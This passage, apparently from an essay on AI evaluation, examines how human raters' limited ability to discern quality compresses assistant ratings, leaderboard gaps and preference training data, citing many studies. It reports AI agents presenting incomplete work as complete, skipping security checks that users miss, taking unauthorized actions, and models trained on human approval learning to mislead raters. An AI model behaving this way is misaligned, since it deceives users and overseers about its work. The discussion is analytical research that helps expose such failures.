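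The participants also had a basis for comparison that users normally lack. They had all built the same house alone at least once before they rated an assistant, and they worked on it with all three helpers. They could remember how long the roof had taken them and notice that this time half of it was already there. But people also get faster with practice and may credit the latest assistant for it, so the researchers balanced the order of the conditions across participants.

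It isn't clear which of these features mattered most. A follow-up study could hide the blueprint from half the participants, or let half of them skip the unassisted builds, to test whether the gap between the two AIs narrows.

The two assistants also differed greatly. In the simulation, the planning AI saved 66 actions and the imitating AI saved 4, a difference that even raters with low sensitivity would probably have noticed. The 1.4-point gap could still be smaller than the difference warranted, since there is no independent estimate of how large the gap should have been.

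The participants reported their previous experience with Minecraft and video games. The paper gives the distribution of their answers but doesn't break the ratings down by experience, so it doesn't show whether beginners distinguished between the assistants as well as experienced players did. Two groups of eight would have been too small for a precise comparison anyway.

### People who gained more and people who gained nothing

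Experts may rate assistants alike because they need no help. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) measured how much people at different skill levels gain from an AI's help. The study recruited 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online game in which the public helps Alzheimer's researchers find blocked blood vessels in videos of mouse brains. After some practice, the volunteers judged 40 videos alone. They then judged two sets of 40 with an AI suggesting an answer for each video, and saw the correct answers afterwards only in the first set. The AI was simulated, with its accuracy fixed at exactly 75%.

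| Volunteers | Correct when working alone | Correct with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 low performers | 51% | 67% |
| 33 middling performers | 68% | 74% |
| 9 high performers | 88% | 88% |

The same assistant improved the first group's performance by 16 percentage points and apparently didn't help the last group at all. An honest high performer should rate it unhelpful, and would have to give the same rating to an assistant with 60% accuracy.

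The zero gain for the high performers is somewhat uncertain, because Inkpen and colleagues chose the groups by their scores on those 40 unassisted videos, which favors people who happened to do well on them. In the practice round the same nine people scored 83%, so the AI may have helped them a little.

Volunteers rated the AI after the last round, and their ratings were related to whether they had improved with it. The 30 who had improved found it more helpful (p = 0.023) and were more satisfied with it (p = 0.015) than the 11 who had got worse. The published test statistic implies that if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had improved would have given the higher helpfulness rating roughly 70% of the time, counting ties as half.

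However, the ratings may have been informative because a good opinion of the AI caused the gain, rather than because people noticed it. Someone who thinks well of the AI will follow its advice more often, and for most of the volunteers its advice was better than their own judgment. Six people wrote that they had ignored the AI, and four of them did worse in the final round than they had done alone.

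The volunteers also rated the AI's performance higher when they stopped seeing the correct answers. Their average rating was 2.45 out of 5 after the round with answers and 3.32 after the round without them, although the AI's accuracy was 75% in both. They may have got used to it, but the more obvious explanation is that they could no longer see its mistakes. Their ratings of their own performance hardly changed (3.19 and 3.06).

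The volunteers were poor at recognizing what kind of mistakes the AI made. One version missed 45% of the blocked vessels but raised a false alarm on only 5% of the flowing ones. Of the 17 volunteers who used it and answered a question about its mistakes, only 4 knew that it made more of them on blocked vessels. Another version had the opposite weakness, and 5 of 16 people identified it. Most of the others thought the AI made both kinds of mistake equally often. All of these people had just seen the correct answers to 40 videos. Users can evidently judge fairly well whether an assistant helped them without knowing where it is unreliable.

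### When novices separate versions and experts don't

The laptop study, *I don't know anything about laptops!*, produced the reverse of the usual pattern. Its 251 participants answered a chatbot's questions about what they needed in a computer, and the chatbot recommended specifications such as 8–16 GB of memory. One version gave only the specifications, while the others added a performance category ("mid-range"), an explanation of what the part does, or both.

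For the helpfulness question, participants saw screenshots of two recommendations and rated how helpful the added information was for understanding them. They didn't rate the chatbot as a whole, and those who had used the plain version weren't asked this question.

| Added information | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Performance category | 2.97 | 4.04 |
| Explanation | 3.88 | 4.14 |
| Both | 4.20 | 3.92 |

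Novices rated the version with both additions 1.23 points above the one with categories alone, while experts rated it 0.12 points lower. The paper doesn't test whether these two gaps differ, but a rough calculation from its averages and standard deviations puts the difference at about 1.35 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 2.2. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 30 to 35 people in each cell.

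This fits the earlier account of expertise, because the question asked whether an explanation helped users understand, which they can judge for themselves. Novices have the most to gain from an explanation, since "mid-range" means little to someone who doesn't know what memory is for. When asked what further information they would have liked, 60% of the novices with the category version described confusion about the technical terms, compared with 34% of those who had both additions. Experts, as suggested earlier, didn't need the explanations.

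It's a little odd that they still gave each addition about 4 out of 5. Perhaps they were rating how helpful it would be to people in general.

The participants also rated the accuracy of the recommendations, and could answer "I don't know". Fifty-three of the 125 novices chose this answer, compared with 13 of the 126 experts. The novices who did give a score averaged 3.83, almost the same as the experts' 3.94. Many novices recognized that they couldn't judge accuracy, although they had clear views on the explanations. Most rating forms don't offer an "I don't know" option. If these 53 novices had been forced to choose a number, they would probably have given every version much the same one.

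Every version recommended the same specifications, so the study couldn't test whether participants would notice bad advice. It also didn't measure outcomes. Novices reported learning more from the versions with explanations (3.73 and 3.97 out of 5, compared with 2.86 for the plain version), but nobody tested what they had learned or watched them buy a laptop. Participants rated their own expertise, and those who chose 5 to 7 on a seven-point scale counted as experts.

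### Similar ratings at every level of expertise

The students in *ExPerT* gave similar helpfulness ratings whatever their expertise, but those with more expertise did better on a quiz. Forty students used a chatbot to research three topics, in chemistry, computer science and accounting, for 25 minutes each, and then answered nine questions. Those who called themselves novices in a topic averaged between 5.1 and 5.8 correct answers, while those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged more than 7. Novices also found the work much more demanding (11.6 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 6.2). Yet the two groups rated their own success almost identically, at 9.2 and 9.5 out of 20.

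The quiz measured what students knew at the end, but without a quiz beforehand, it can't show how much the chatbot added. If the novices would have got 2 questions right at the start and the experts 7, the novices gained far more than the experts despite the similar helpfulness ratings. If the novices could already have got 5 right, the chatbot did little for either group and both groups' ratings were too generous. A short test before the session would have distinguished these cases.

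In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated how satisfied they were with different answers to questions they had asked before. One answer was an ordinary response, and another was written for the level of expertise the student had reported for that question.

| Self-rated expertise on the question | Ordinary answer | Adapted answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (291 questions) | 3.60 | 4.08 | 0.48 |
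| Beginner (72) | 3.49 | 4.15 | 0.66 |
| Intermediate (90) | 3.66 | 3.67 | 0.01 |
| Proficient (44) | 3.57 | 3.89 | 0.32 |
| Expert (25) | 3.52 | 4.28 | 0.76 |

Satisfaction with the ordinary answers varied little with expertise. The gap between ordinary and adapted answers was largest for the experts, as the compression account predicts, but it didn't grow steadily with expertise, and the last row covers only 25 questions. The same student could be a novice on one question and proficient on the next, so the rows aren't separate groups of people.

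As with the laptop explanations, students can tell whether an answer suits their level, so the novices' gap of about half a point is easy to understand. The two versions did not differ in correctness, which students would have found much harder to judge in an answer about accounting for subsidiaries.

### Experienced programmers misjudging their own speed

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that programmers' preferences for AI assistants did not correlate with their own performance, even though programmers can run the code and see whether it works. More than 200 programmers solved coding problems with help from one of several language models, which either completed their code or answered questions in a chat. Models with better benchmark scores made people more productive, although not in proportion to the scores. The researchers inferred preference from how often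 people accepted or copied a model's code. People accept a suggestion in a second or two, often before running the code, so acceptance may be less informative than a considered rating at the end.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked expert software developers how AI affected the time their work took. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for years. A random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had shortened it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

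The developers knew when they started and finished, so their error must lie in estimating how long they would have needed without AI. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it, a developer who believes that AI saved 20% must think the task would otherwise have taken 119/0.8, or about 149 minutes. That overestimates the time needed without AI by about half. Years of experience with the code didn't prevent this error. Working without AI on other tasks didn't prevent it either, perhaps because no two tasks were alike, whereas the Minecraft players had built the same house.

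The trial shows a bias, not compression, because it didn't compare a strong assistant with a weak one. If developers overestimate their unassisted time by the same amount whichever assistant they use, they would be too generous to all of them but could still rank them correctly. The bias could distort rankings if some assistants create a stronger illusion of speed than others, for example by making the work feel easier while producing more code to check.

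The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown shouldn't be taken as a description of current ones. METR started a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now appeared to be about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks for which they most wanted it, knowing they might be randomly assigned to do them without it. As more people come to depend on assistants, it is becoming harder for both researchers and users to observe how work would have gone without them.

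## What compressed judgments do to leaderboards

Leaderboards convert votes into points, so voters who can't tell two models apart shrink the better model's lead. On the Elo-type scale that Arena uses, a lead of d points corresponds to a win rate of

P(better model wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead therefore means winning 64% of votes. Suppose 30% of voters prefer the better model at that rate, while the other 70% see no difference and pick at random. The better model's share of the whole vote is then

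0.3 × 64% + 0.7 × 50% = 54.2%

which corresponds to a lead of only about 29 points.

The order is still right, but an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level takes about 1,100 votes from the mixed pool, compared with about 100 from informed voters alone. Random voters also limit how large a lead can get. Even if every informed voter chose the better model, that model would win only 65% of the votes, a lead of about 108 points.

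Random votes don't reverse the order in the long run, but a shared preference for something other than quality can. If the uninformed 70% favor the weaker model 57% of the time, perhaps because its answers are longer, the better model's share of votes falls to 49.3% and it trails by about 5 rating points. The models tie at 56%, so a mild preference among uninformed voters can cancel a much stronger one among informed voters.

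Ties have the same effect as random votes if each counts as half a win for both models. In late 2026, first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard were 29 points apart with ties included and 36 points apart in Arena's version without ties, which uses about a quarter fewer votes. Some of those ties will be accurate, because two answers can be equally good.

On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 text models, ranked from 9.2 million votes. The top 15 were within 34 points of each other, so the first would beat the fifteenth in about 55% of votes. Nobody knows what share of the voters can tell these models apart. If 30% can and the rest vote at random, the votes of that 30% alone would put the first and fifteenth about 117 points apart.

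### Different annotators, same ranking

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested how much a ranking depends on who supplies the judgments. The main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons between responses by six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. Their verdicts differed in 23.6% if we also count cases where only one group called a tie.

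Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Jha found the same pattern in MT-Bench, a benchmark with a different set of six models, whose authors and a group of recruited experts judged the same responses. These two groups chose opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 comparisons on which each group was unanimous, but they also ranked the models in the same order.

A ranking can stay the same despite so many reversals because each model's score is an average over many comparisons, and a model that loses some of them when the annotators change will win others. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. The change in the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. That is small compared with the 11.1-point gap between one pair of neighbors in the ranking, but another pair was only 0.8 points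 apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed position in 28% of the resamples.

Scores are closer together on longer leaderboards. Ten models spread evenly over the same range would be 2.2 points apart, so each of the nine neighboring pairs would have about a 20% chance of swapping ranks. The chance of at least one swap is then roughly 1 − 0.8⁹, or 0.87. Jha's more precise figures are 0.86 for ten models and 0.9997 for twenty.

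This extrapolation assumes that changes in win rates are independent between models and normally distributed, and Jha had only six models to check it against. But real leaderboards can be more crowded than the calculation assumes. Near a win rate of 50%, 2.6 percentage points correspond to about 18 Elo points, which is more than half the gap between first and fifteenth place on the text leaderboard. If replacing its voters with experts had an effect of that size, the order near the top could change considerably.

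It's less clear that expertise caused the disagreements. The two experts in MultiPref disagreed with each other in 50.1% of all comparisons, so two groups of experts would also have reached opposite verdicts some of the time. Suppose all four annotators were interchangeable and each chose the more popular response 82% of the time. Ignoring ties, the two pairs would then name opposite winners in about 9% of the comparisons where the members of each pair agreed with each other. The MT-Bench result is another reason for doubt, since the reversal rate was nearly as high although neither group consisted of novices.

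Jha also doesn't report whether the strongest models lost ground and the weakest gained when crowdworkers replaced experts, which we would expect if crowdworkers' ratings were more compressed. The study is good evidence that a ranking's stability depends on how far apart the models are, but it doesn't measure how much novices compress those gaps.

The share of opposite winners also depends on the rule for breaking ties in split pairs, ranging from 2.5% to 29.8% of all 10,461 comparisons. The low figure comes from counting every split pair as a tie and represents about 260 comparisons, roughly the same number as 9.2% of the 2,885 unanimous ones. Four of the five rules left the ranking unchanged, but the fifth, a hypothetical one, moved four of the six models. Jha attributes that exception to annotators choosing the second response far more often than the first.

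### AI judges and the crowd's verdicts

Language models increasingly act as judges in place of people, and developers often defend them by reporting how well they agree with human verdicts. Jha had three open-weight models judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons each, showing the two responses in both orders. All three agreed more often with the crowd's majority than with the experts':

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd |
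|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

These figures cover only the comparisons where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Jha had chosen in advance a main analysis that used all the comparisons. In that analysis, the differences shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 percentage points, and two of the three confidence intervals reached zero. The lean toward the crowd is consistent across models, but it's small and not firmly established.

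Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but could not test this. A simpler possibility is that the crowd's labels were less noisy than the experts', which would make them easier for any judge to match. Jha first favored this explanation, then withdrew it because it implied that the most consistent judges should lean toward the crowd most, and they leaned least. Withdrawing it seems premature, because the largest and smallest leans differ by only 3.2 percentage points and each has a margin of error of about 3 points. Knowing how often the two crowdworkers agreed with each other would help, but Jha reports this only for the experts.

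The AI judges had larger problems than their tendency to side with the crowd. Swapping the order of the responses reversed their preference in 24% to 45% of comparisons. When Jha changed only the required reply format, one judge repeated its earlier verdict just 47.2% of the time. The judges may also favor their own responses, since Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges preferred their own 70% more often than people did.

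Arena has nevertheless offered automatic ratings since July 2026 for new models that don't yet have enough votes. It describes these ratings as calibrated. If that means they are adjusted to predict its users' votes, they will reproduce those users' oversights.

### Arena Expert

Arena's expert leaderboard might seem to solve the problem. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from December 1, 2025, two models that were almost level on general prompts were far apart on expert ones:

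| | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |
| Opus's lead | −5 | 105 |
| Opus's expected share of votes | 49% | 65% |

LMArena's explanation is that experts have higher standards, but the category selects prompts, not voters. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), expert prompts require deep reasoning and ask for something specific, and they make up about 5.5% of the total. People who write such prompts probably know more about the subject than most voters.

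Harder questions and better judges are therefore confounded. Opus may have pulled ahead because it was much better than Grok at hard tasks and only about as good at easy ones. In that case, the general score was accurate for general prompts. Or Opus may have been better at both, but only the people who write hard prompts noticed. The mix of subjects probably also differs between hard and general prompts.

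If voters' low sensitivity were the whole explanation, moving to expert prompts should spread the scores apart, raising strong models and lowering weak ones without changing their order. Much of the data fits this. OpenAI's GPT-5 and later models gained between 14 and 35 points, while its GPT-4 family lost between 13 and 39, and Google's small Gemma models lost between 33 and 70. Grok 4.1 doesn't fit, because it had a high general score and still lost 25 points. If expert prompts supplied 5.5% of the general votes, Grok must have led Opus by about 11 points on the rest. That lead may be due to chance, or voters with ordinary questions may have liked something about Grok that mattered less to people with hard ones.

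LMArena's chosen example, Opus 4.5, had the largest gain of all 139 models in the analysis, and the most extreme result in a large set is usually partly due to luck. The version of Opus 4.5 that reasons at length before answering gained only 52 points.

Scale, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, comes closer to separating the effect of the voter from the effect of the prompt. Its contributors use a chat application that occasionally asks them to compare two models, and Scale knows their occupations from their résumés. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong et al., 2026) analyzed 108,176 of these comparisons and found that profession affected which model people chose, even after controlling for prompt topic (p < 0.001). In the 32,535 comparisons on coding tasks, software engineers favored the Claude 4.5 models more than other people did.

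With so many votes, even a small effect is statistically significant. The test statistic was 305, whereas it would average 209 if profession made no difference. Spread over all the votes, that excess corresponds to a typical change in win rate of roughly 1.5 percentage points, about as much as win rates for MultiPref's models changed when the annotators changed. Prompt difficulty is still a confounder because the researchers controlled for topic but not difficulty, and doctors and lawyers asked far harder questions in their own fields than other people did. Gu and colleagues don't report whether professionals' votes widened the gaps between models overall or only changed their order.

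Arena could separate the two explanations by showing the same pairs of answers, for both kinds of prompt, to verified experts and to ordinary users. The prompts would explain the gap if Opus led by 105 points on expert prompts with both groups, and the voters would explain it if the lead appeared only among the experts.

The expert category still seems to be available. Arena added a new model to it in April 2026, according to the changelog, and the help pages include instructions for selecting it among the text leaderboard's filters. Arena also has eight occupational categories, which again sort prompts rather than people. These don't always separate models better than the overall text leaderboard does. On November 22, 2026, the top two models in the software and IT category were 1 point apart, compared with 7 points for the top two overall.

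### Style control and blind voting

Arena's main defense against bias is style control. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model for differences in length and formatting:

log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + β × (style of A − style of B)

The analyst estimates β and the scores together from the votes. If voters tend to choose the longer answer, β is positive, and part of a long-winded assistant's wins counts as an effect of length instead of quality. In the example at the start of this section, where 70% of voters favored the weaker model for its longer answers, perfect style control would put the better model back in front, but by only about 29 points, because the correction can't supply the judgments of quality that those voters never made.

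The correction also adjusts only for features that somebody has thought to measure. Arena later added sentiment control, for example, because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. The correction also removes some real quality when a longer answer is better because it includes a warning that a shorter one omits. Finally, it uses the same β for every voter. In the study of AI fiction described earlier, polished AI-like prose attracted general readers and put off trained ones, so a single coefficient would be wrong for both groups.

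Arena has used the same method for other biases. In 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. It found that voters favored the response on the left, and that models did better if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the chat. It added a term for each bias. If models are assigned to sides at random, a voter who always chooses the left-hand response is effectively voting at random, which compresses the gaps between models without favoring any of them.

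Arena also removes votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary, which should catch those who click without reading but probably not careful novices.

Blind voting protects the results from the effects of reputation and of expectations like those in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, but it doesn't make errors easier to see.

### Picking the best of many versions

Developers can also exploit a leaderboard by choosing what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, let some companies test many unreleased models and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena, which disputed the findings, had its own business to defend.

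Choosing the highest of several scores favors luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who can hide the lower score still benefits from the noise. With a margin of error of about 20 points, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

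The size of the advantage in practice is less certain. Singh and colleagues estimate about 50 points for 20 versions in their simulation, but about 100 points for 10 elsewhere in the paper. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Even 11 points is about the distance between fifth and thirteenth place on the current text leaderboard.

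Arena also argued that it is good to help developers find their best model, which is true if voters can recognize it. If they respond mostly to tone and length, testing 27 versions will find the one whose tone and length they like most. Since September 2025, if Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because of style, since the new voters have the same tastes.

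Meta's case involved both. The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying Meta should have made clearer that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Developers can also train on prompts and votes from the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that this test has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so it can't show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard. But we would expect a large gain on one test without similar gains elsewhere if the model had learned to suit the judge's preferences more than to answer better.

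### Facts and agents' actions

Arena has begun to add information that its users' votes don't contain. In July 2026 it introduced a factuality ranking, based on more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 comparisons. Arena labels the claims as true or false and combines these labels with the votes, giving factuality a default weight of 25%. This addresses errors voters overlook, at least when reliable online sources can settle the question, but it can't detect an important fact that an answer leaves out. The choice of weight is also a judgment about how much accuracy matters. Users see the factual ranking only if they select it, as Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains.

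For agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, Arena stopped relying on pairwise votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, assigns a model to each session at random and compares what happens in the sessions. Arena started with five signals:

| Signal | What someone has to notice |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user approves or disapproves of the result |
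| Praise or complaint | The user comments on the work |
| Steerability | The user corrects a mistake and accepts the fix |
| Recovery from command-line errors | Nothing, because the computer reports the error |
| Calls to tools that don't exist | Nothing, because the call fails |

The first three signals depend on users' judgment, so they can be compressed too. If an agent quietly skips a security check and a user without technical knowledge approves the result, that result counts as a success. Arena itself noticed that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete. The other two signals don't have this weakness, but an agent can run every command without an error and still build the wrong thing.

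Behavioral signals have their own flaws. Steerability originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a correction, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. The error-recovery signal had the same problem, and Arena revised both in the autumn of 2026. By then, its overall agent index combined four signals: task completion, praise or complaint, steerability and command-line reliability. Only command-line reliability clearly doesn't depend on what users notice.

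Arena's Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, looks more promising for this purpose. It covers 27 models in 90,000 agent sessions and tracks failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims that work is finished. A satisfied user may never discover these failures, so the index could show differences between agents that approval ratings miss.

### Equal satisfaction with three products

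Surveys of users can put competing products even closer together than leaderboards do. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed people from technology-focused online communities in late 2025. Respondents rated their satisfaction with each assistant they used, from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Raters | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 1.01 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 1.10 |
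| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 0.86 |

The researchers conclude that the leading products had become closer in perceived quality, though they acknowledge that the five-point scale may have compressed the ratings. Three explanations are worth checking: the products were equally good, the raters missed differences in quality, or the sample was too small to detect a difference.

Sample size is the easiest to check. If we assume the groups contain different people, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between Claude and ChatGPT runs from −0.27 to 0.31. The intervals for the other two pairs are similar. The survey therefore rules out a half-point difference in satisfaction, but not a quarter-point difference. Whether that is precise enough depends on the raters' sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 0.4, as in the earlier worked example, a difference of 0.3 in their ratings would correspond to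 0.75 on the experts' scale.

The raters did distinguish between assistants in some cases. They gave Meta's Llama an average of 2.95, although only 21 people rated it. On technical tasks, they rated Claude at 4.00 and Google's Gemini at 3.19, a significant difference. Claude also scored higher than ChatGPT on technical tasks (4.00 to 3.65) but lower on content creation (3.14 to 3.46). Equal overall satisfaction could therefore hide strengths and weaknesses that cancel out.

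If low sensitivity explained the parity, people with more technical knowledge should have rated the products further apart. Technical users rated Claude 0.16 points above ChatGPT, while non-technical users rated it 0.13 points below. But the difference between these gaps has a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so it could easily be chance.

Self-selection may be a better explanation than any of the three. Most respondents used several assistants, and people tend to keep the ones that suit them and drop the rest. A programmer who likes Claude's code and a student who likes ChatGPT's explanations can be equally satisfied, even if each would be disappointed with the other's choice. Satisfaction also reflects price and expectations, and more than 90% of DeepSeek's users paid nothing for it.

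The largest difference in the survey was between two groups rating ChatGPT. Those who started with it rated it 4.16, while those who came to it from another assistant rated it 2.82. Compared with that 1.34-point gap, the 0.02 points between the three leading products are very weak evidence of which one is better.

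## What compressed judgments do to preference data

On a leaderboard, mistaken votes for a model can cancel mistaken votes against it, so crowdworkers and experts could rank MultiPref's models identically even if they preferred opposite responses in some comparisons. This canceling helps less in training, because a reward model learns from individual comparisons which features of a response people prefer. Where the two groups disagree, the experts' label would train the reward model to score one response higher, and the crowdworkers' label would train it to favor the other.

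Wrong labels can cancel out in training too, but only if they are unrelated to the content of the responses. If raters tend to miss errors in well-written answers, the reward model can learn to reward good writing more than correctness.

### When every difference shrinks equally

Suppose raters register only a fifth of every difference in quality, so the reward model's scores end up a fifth as far apart as they should be. This does less harm than one might expect, because of how developers use the scores. They train the assistant to maximize

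average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The penalty stops the assistant from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, and β sets its strength. The ideal result of this training has a known form, which Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, use as their starting point:

new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Dividing every reward by 5 therefore has the same effect as multiplying β by 5, and the developer can undo it by dividing β by 5. If the starting model is equally likely to give two responses and β is 0.2, a reward lead of 0.6 makes the better one 20 times as likely as the other. If compression shrinks the lead to 0.12, the better one is only 1.8 times as likely, but lowering β to 0.04 restores the factor of 20. Developers who tune β by checking the results may correct for compression without knowing about it.

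The correction requires more data, because the developer needs about 25 times as many choices to estimate a difference that is a fifth as large with the same relative precision. A weaker penalty also magnifies the reward model's errors, which don't shrink along with the real differences.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the effect of uncorrected compression. They simulated raters who chose between responses according to a large model's scores. One kind of simulated rater compressed the scores uniformly, dividing every score difference by a constant before choosing. On a dialogue dataset, raising the constant from about 1 to about 5 increased the share of wrong choices from 30% to 45%.

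Gao and colleagues then trained a small model, now long outdated, on the choices using direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Once 40% of the choices were wrong, another ten percentage points of error could cut the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45%, so the choices still held some information. A stronger penalty didn't repair the damage and sometimes made it worse. The formula predicts this for compressed rewards, which need a weaker penalty.

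### When accuracy shrinks more than presentation

Compression does more harm when it affects some qualities more than others. Suppose response A is one unit more accurate than response B, and B is one unit better presented. The correct weights are 1.0 for accuracy and 0.4 for presentation, so A is better by 0.6. The table compares raters who notice everything with two kinds of raters who don't. The last two columns give A's share of the trained assistant's responses if the starting model gave A and B equally often.

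| What raters register | A's lead | A's share, β = 0.2 | A's share, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of both differences | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| A fifth of both | 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12 | 65% | 95% |
| A fifth of the accuracy difference, all of the presentation difference | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 | 27% | Under 1% |

Lowering the penalty corrects for uniform compression but makes the effects of uneven compression worse. No value of β restores A to first place, because the reward model ranks the responses in the wrong order. Under its weights, one unit of presentation now makes up for the loss of up to two units of accuracy, compared with only 0.4 under the true weights.

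These raters give presentation the right weight but see too little of the other quality. Their votes wouldn't look alarming, since 45% would still go to A.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found early evidence in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters see some qualities less clearly than others. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts, such as news summaries and how-to guides, from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The researchers estimated that refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

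Noise in the measurements could partly explain those small weights. The crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and a regression gives too little weight to factual errors when they are measured noisily, even if raters care about them.

Hosking and colleagues got more direct evidence from a follow-up experiment in which they told language models to answer either cautiously or assertively, without showing crowdworkers these instructions. They checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without instructions about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. This resembles the third row of the table, where the less accurate response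 is preferred. The cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality score. But this is only one model, and its training on feedback was not the only way it differed from the others. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did find, however, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that training on fallible human approval raised approval without raising correctness.

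### Random errors in the labels

Researchers have studied random label errors more than uneven compression, because random errors are easy to create by swapping labels. In Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, the researchers reversed 20% or 40% of the labels in existing datasets, which already contained some errors. These are the win rates of a small Llama model against its starting version on dialogue, with GPT-5 as the judge:

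| Training method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO with noise correction | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

Ordinary training adjusts the model most when a label contradicts what the model has already learned. The corrected version gives such labels almost no weight, on the assumption that they are mistakes. This works when fewer than half the labels for any kind of comparison are wrong. In the example with A and B, 55% of raters choose B, so the correction would treat the votes for A as mistakes and make the model more confident in B.

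In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how random errors affect the reward model itself by swapping up to half of the labels in a large dialogue dataset. Wu measured the margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. A small model's margin fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and a larger model's when about 33% were. Yet with 10% of the labels wrong, the share of test pairs that the small model ordered correctly fell by less than one percentage point.

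We would expect uniform compression to produce the halved margin that Wu presents as hidden damage. If a quarter of the labels are swapped, every preference moves halfway toward 50%, and a developer could compensate by halving β. A better sign of damage is that the small model's ranking reversed on 11% of test pairs when 10% of its training labels were wrong, and on 20% when 30% were wrong. Reward models trained on more errors were also worse at picking the best of up to 64 responses, a task that depends only on the order of the scores.

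Random errors don't affect all qualities equally either. As Wu increased the share of swapped labels from 0 to 30%, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern on RewardBench, a test of reward models. When the share of random labels rose from 25% to 75%, accuracy fell from 93% to 87% on ordinary chat comparisons and from 68% to 55% on difficult ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

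A likely reason is that a model can learn to recognize length or tone from relatively few examples but needs many more to learn what makes an answer correct. Even if raters miss the same share of every difference, the subtle qualities may be the first that a reward model with limited data fails to learn.

### Preferences that raters share

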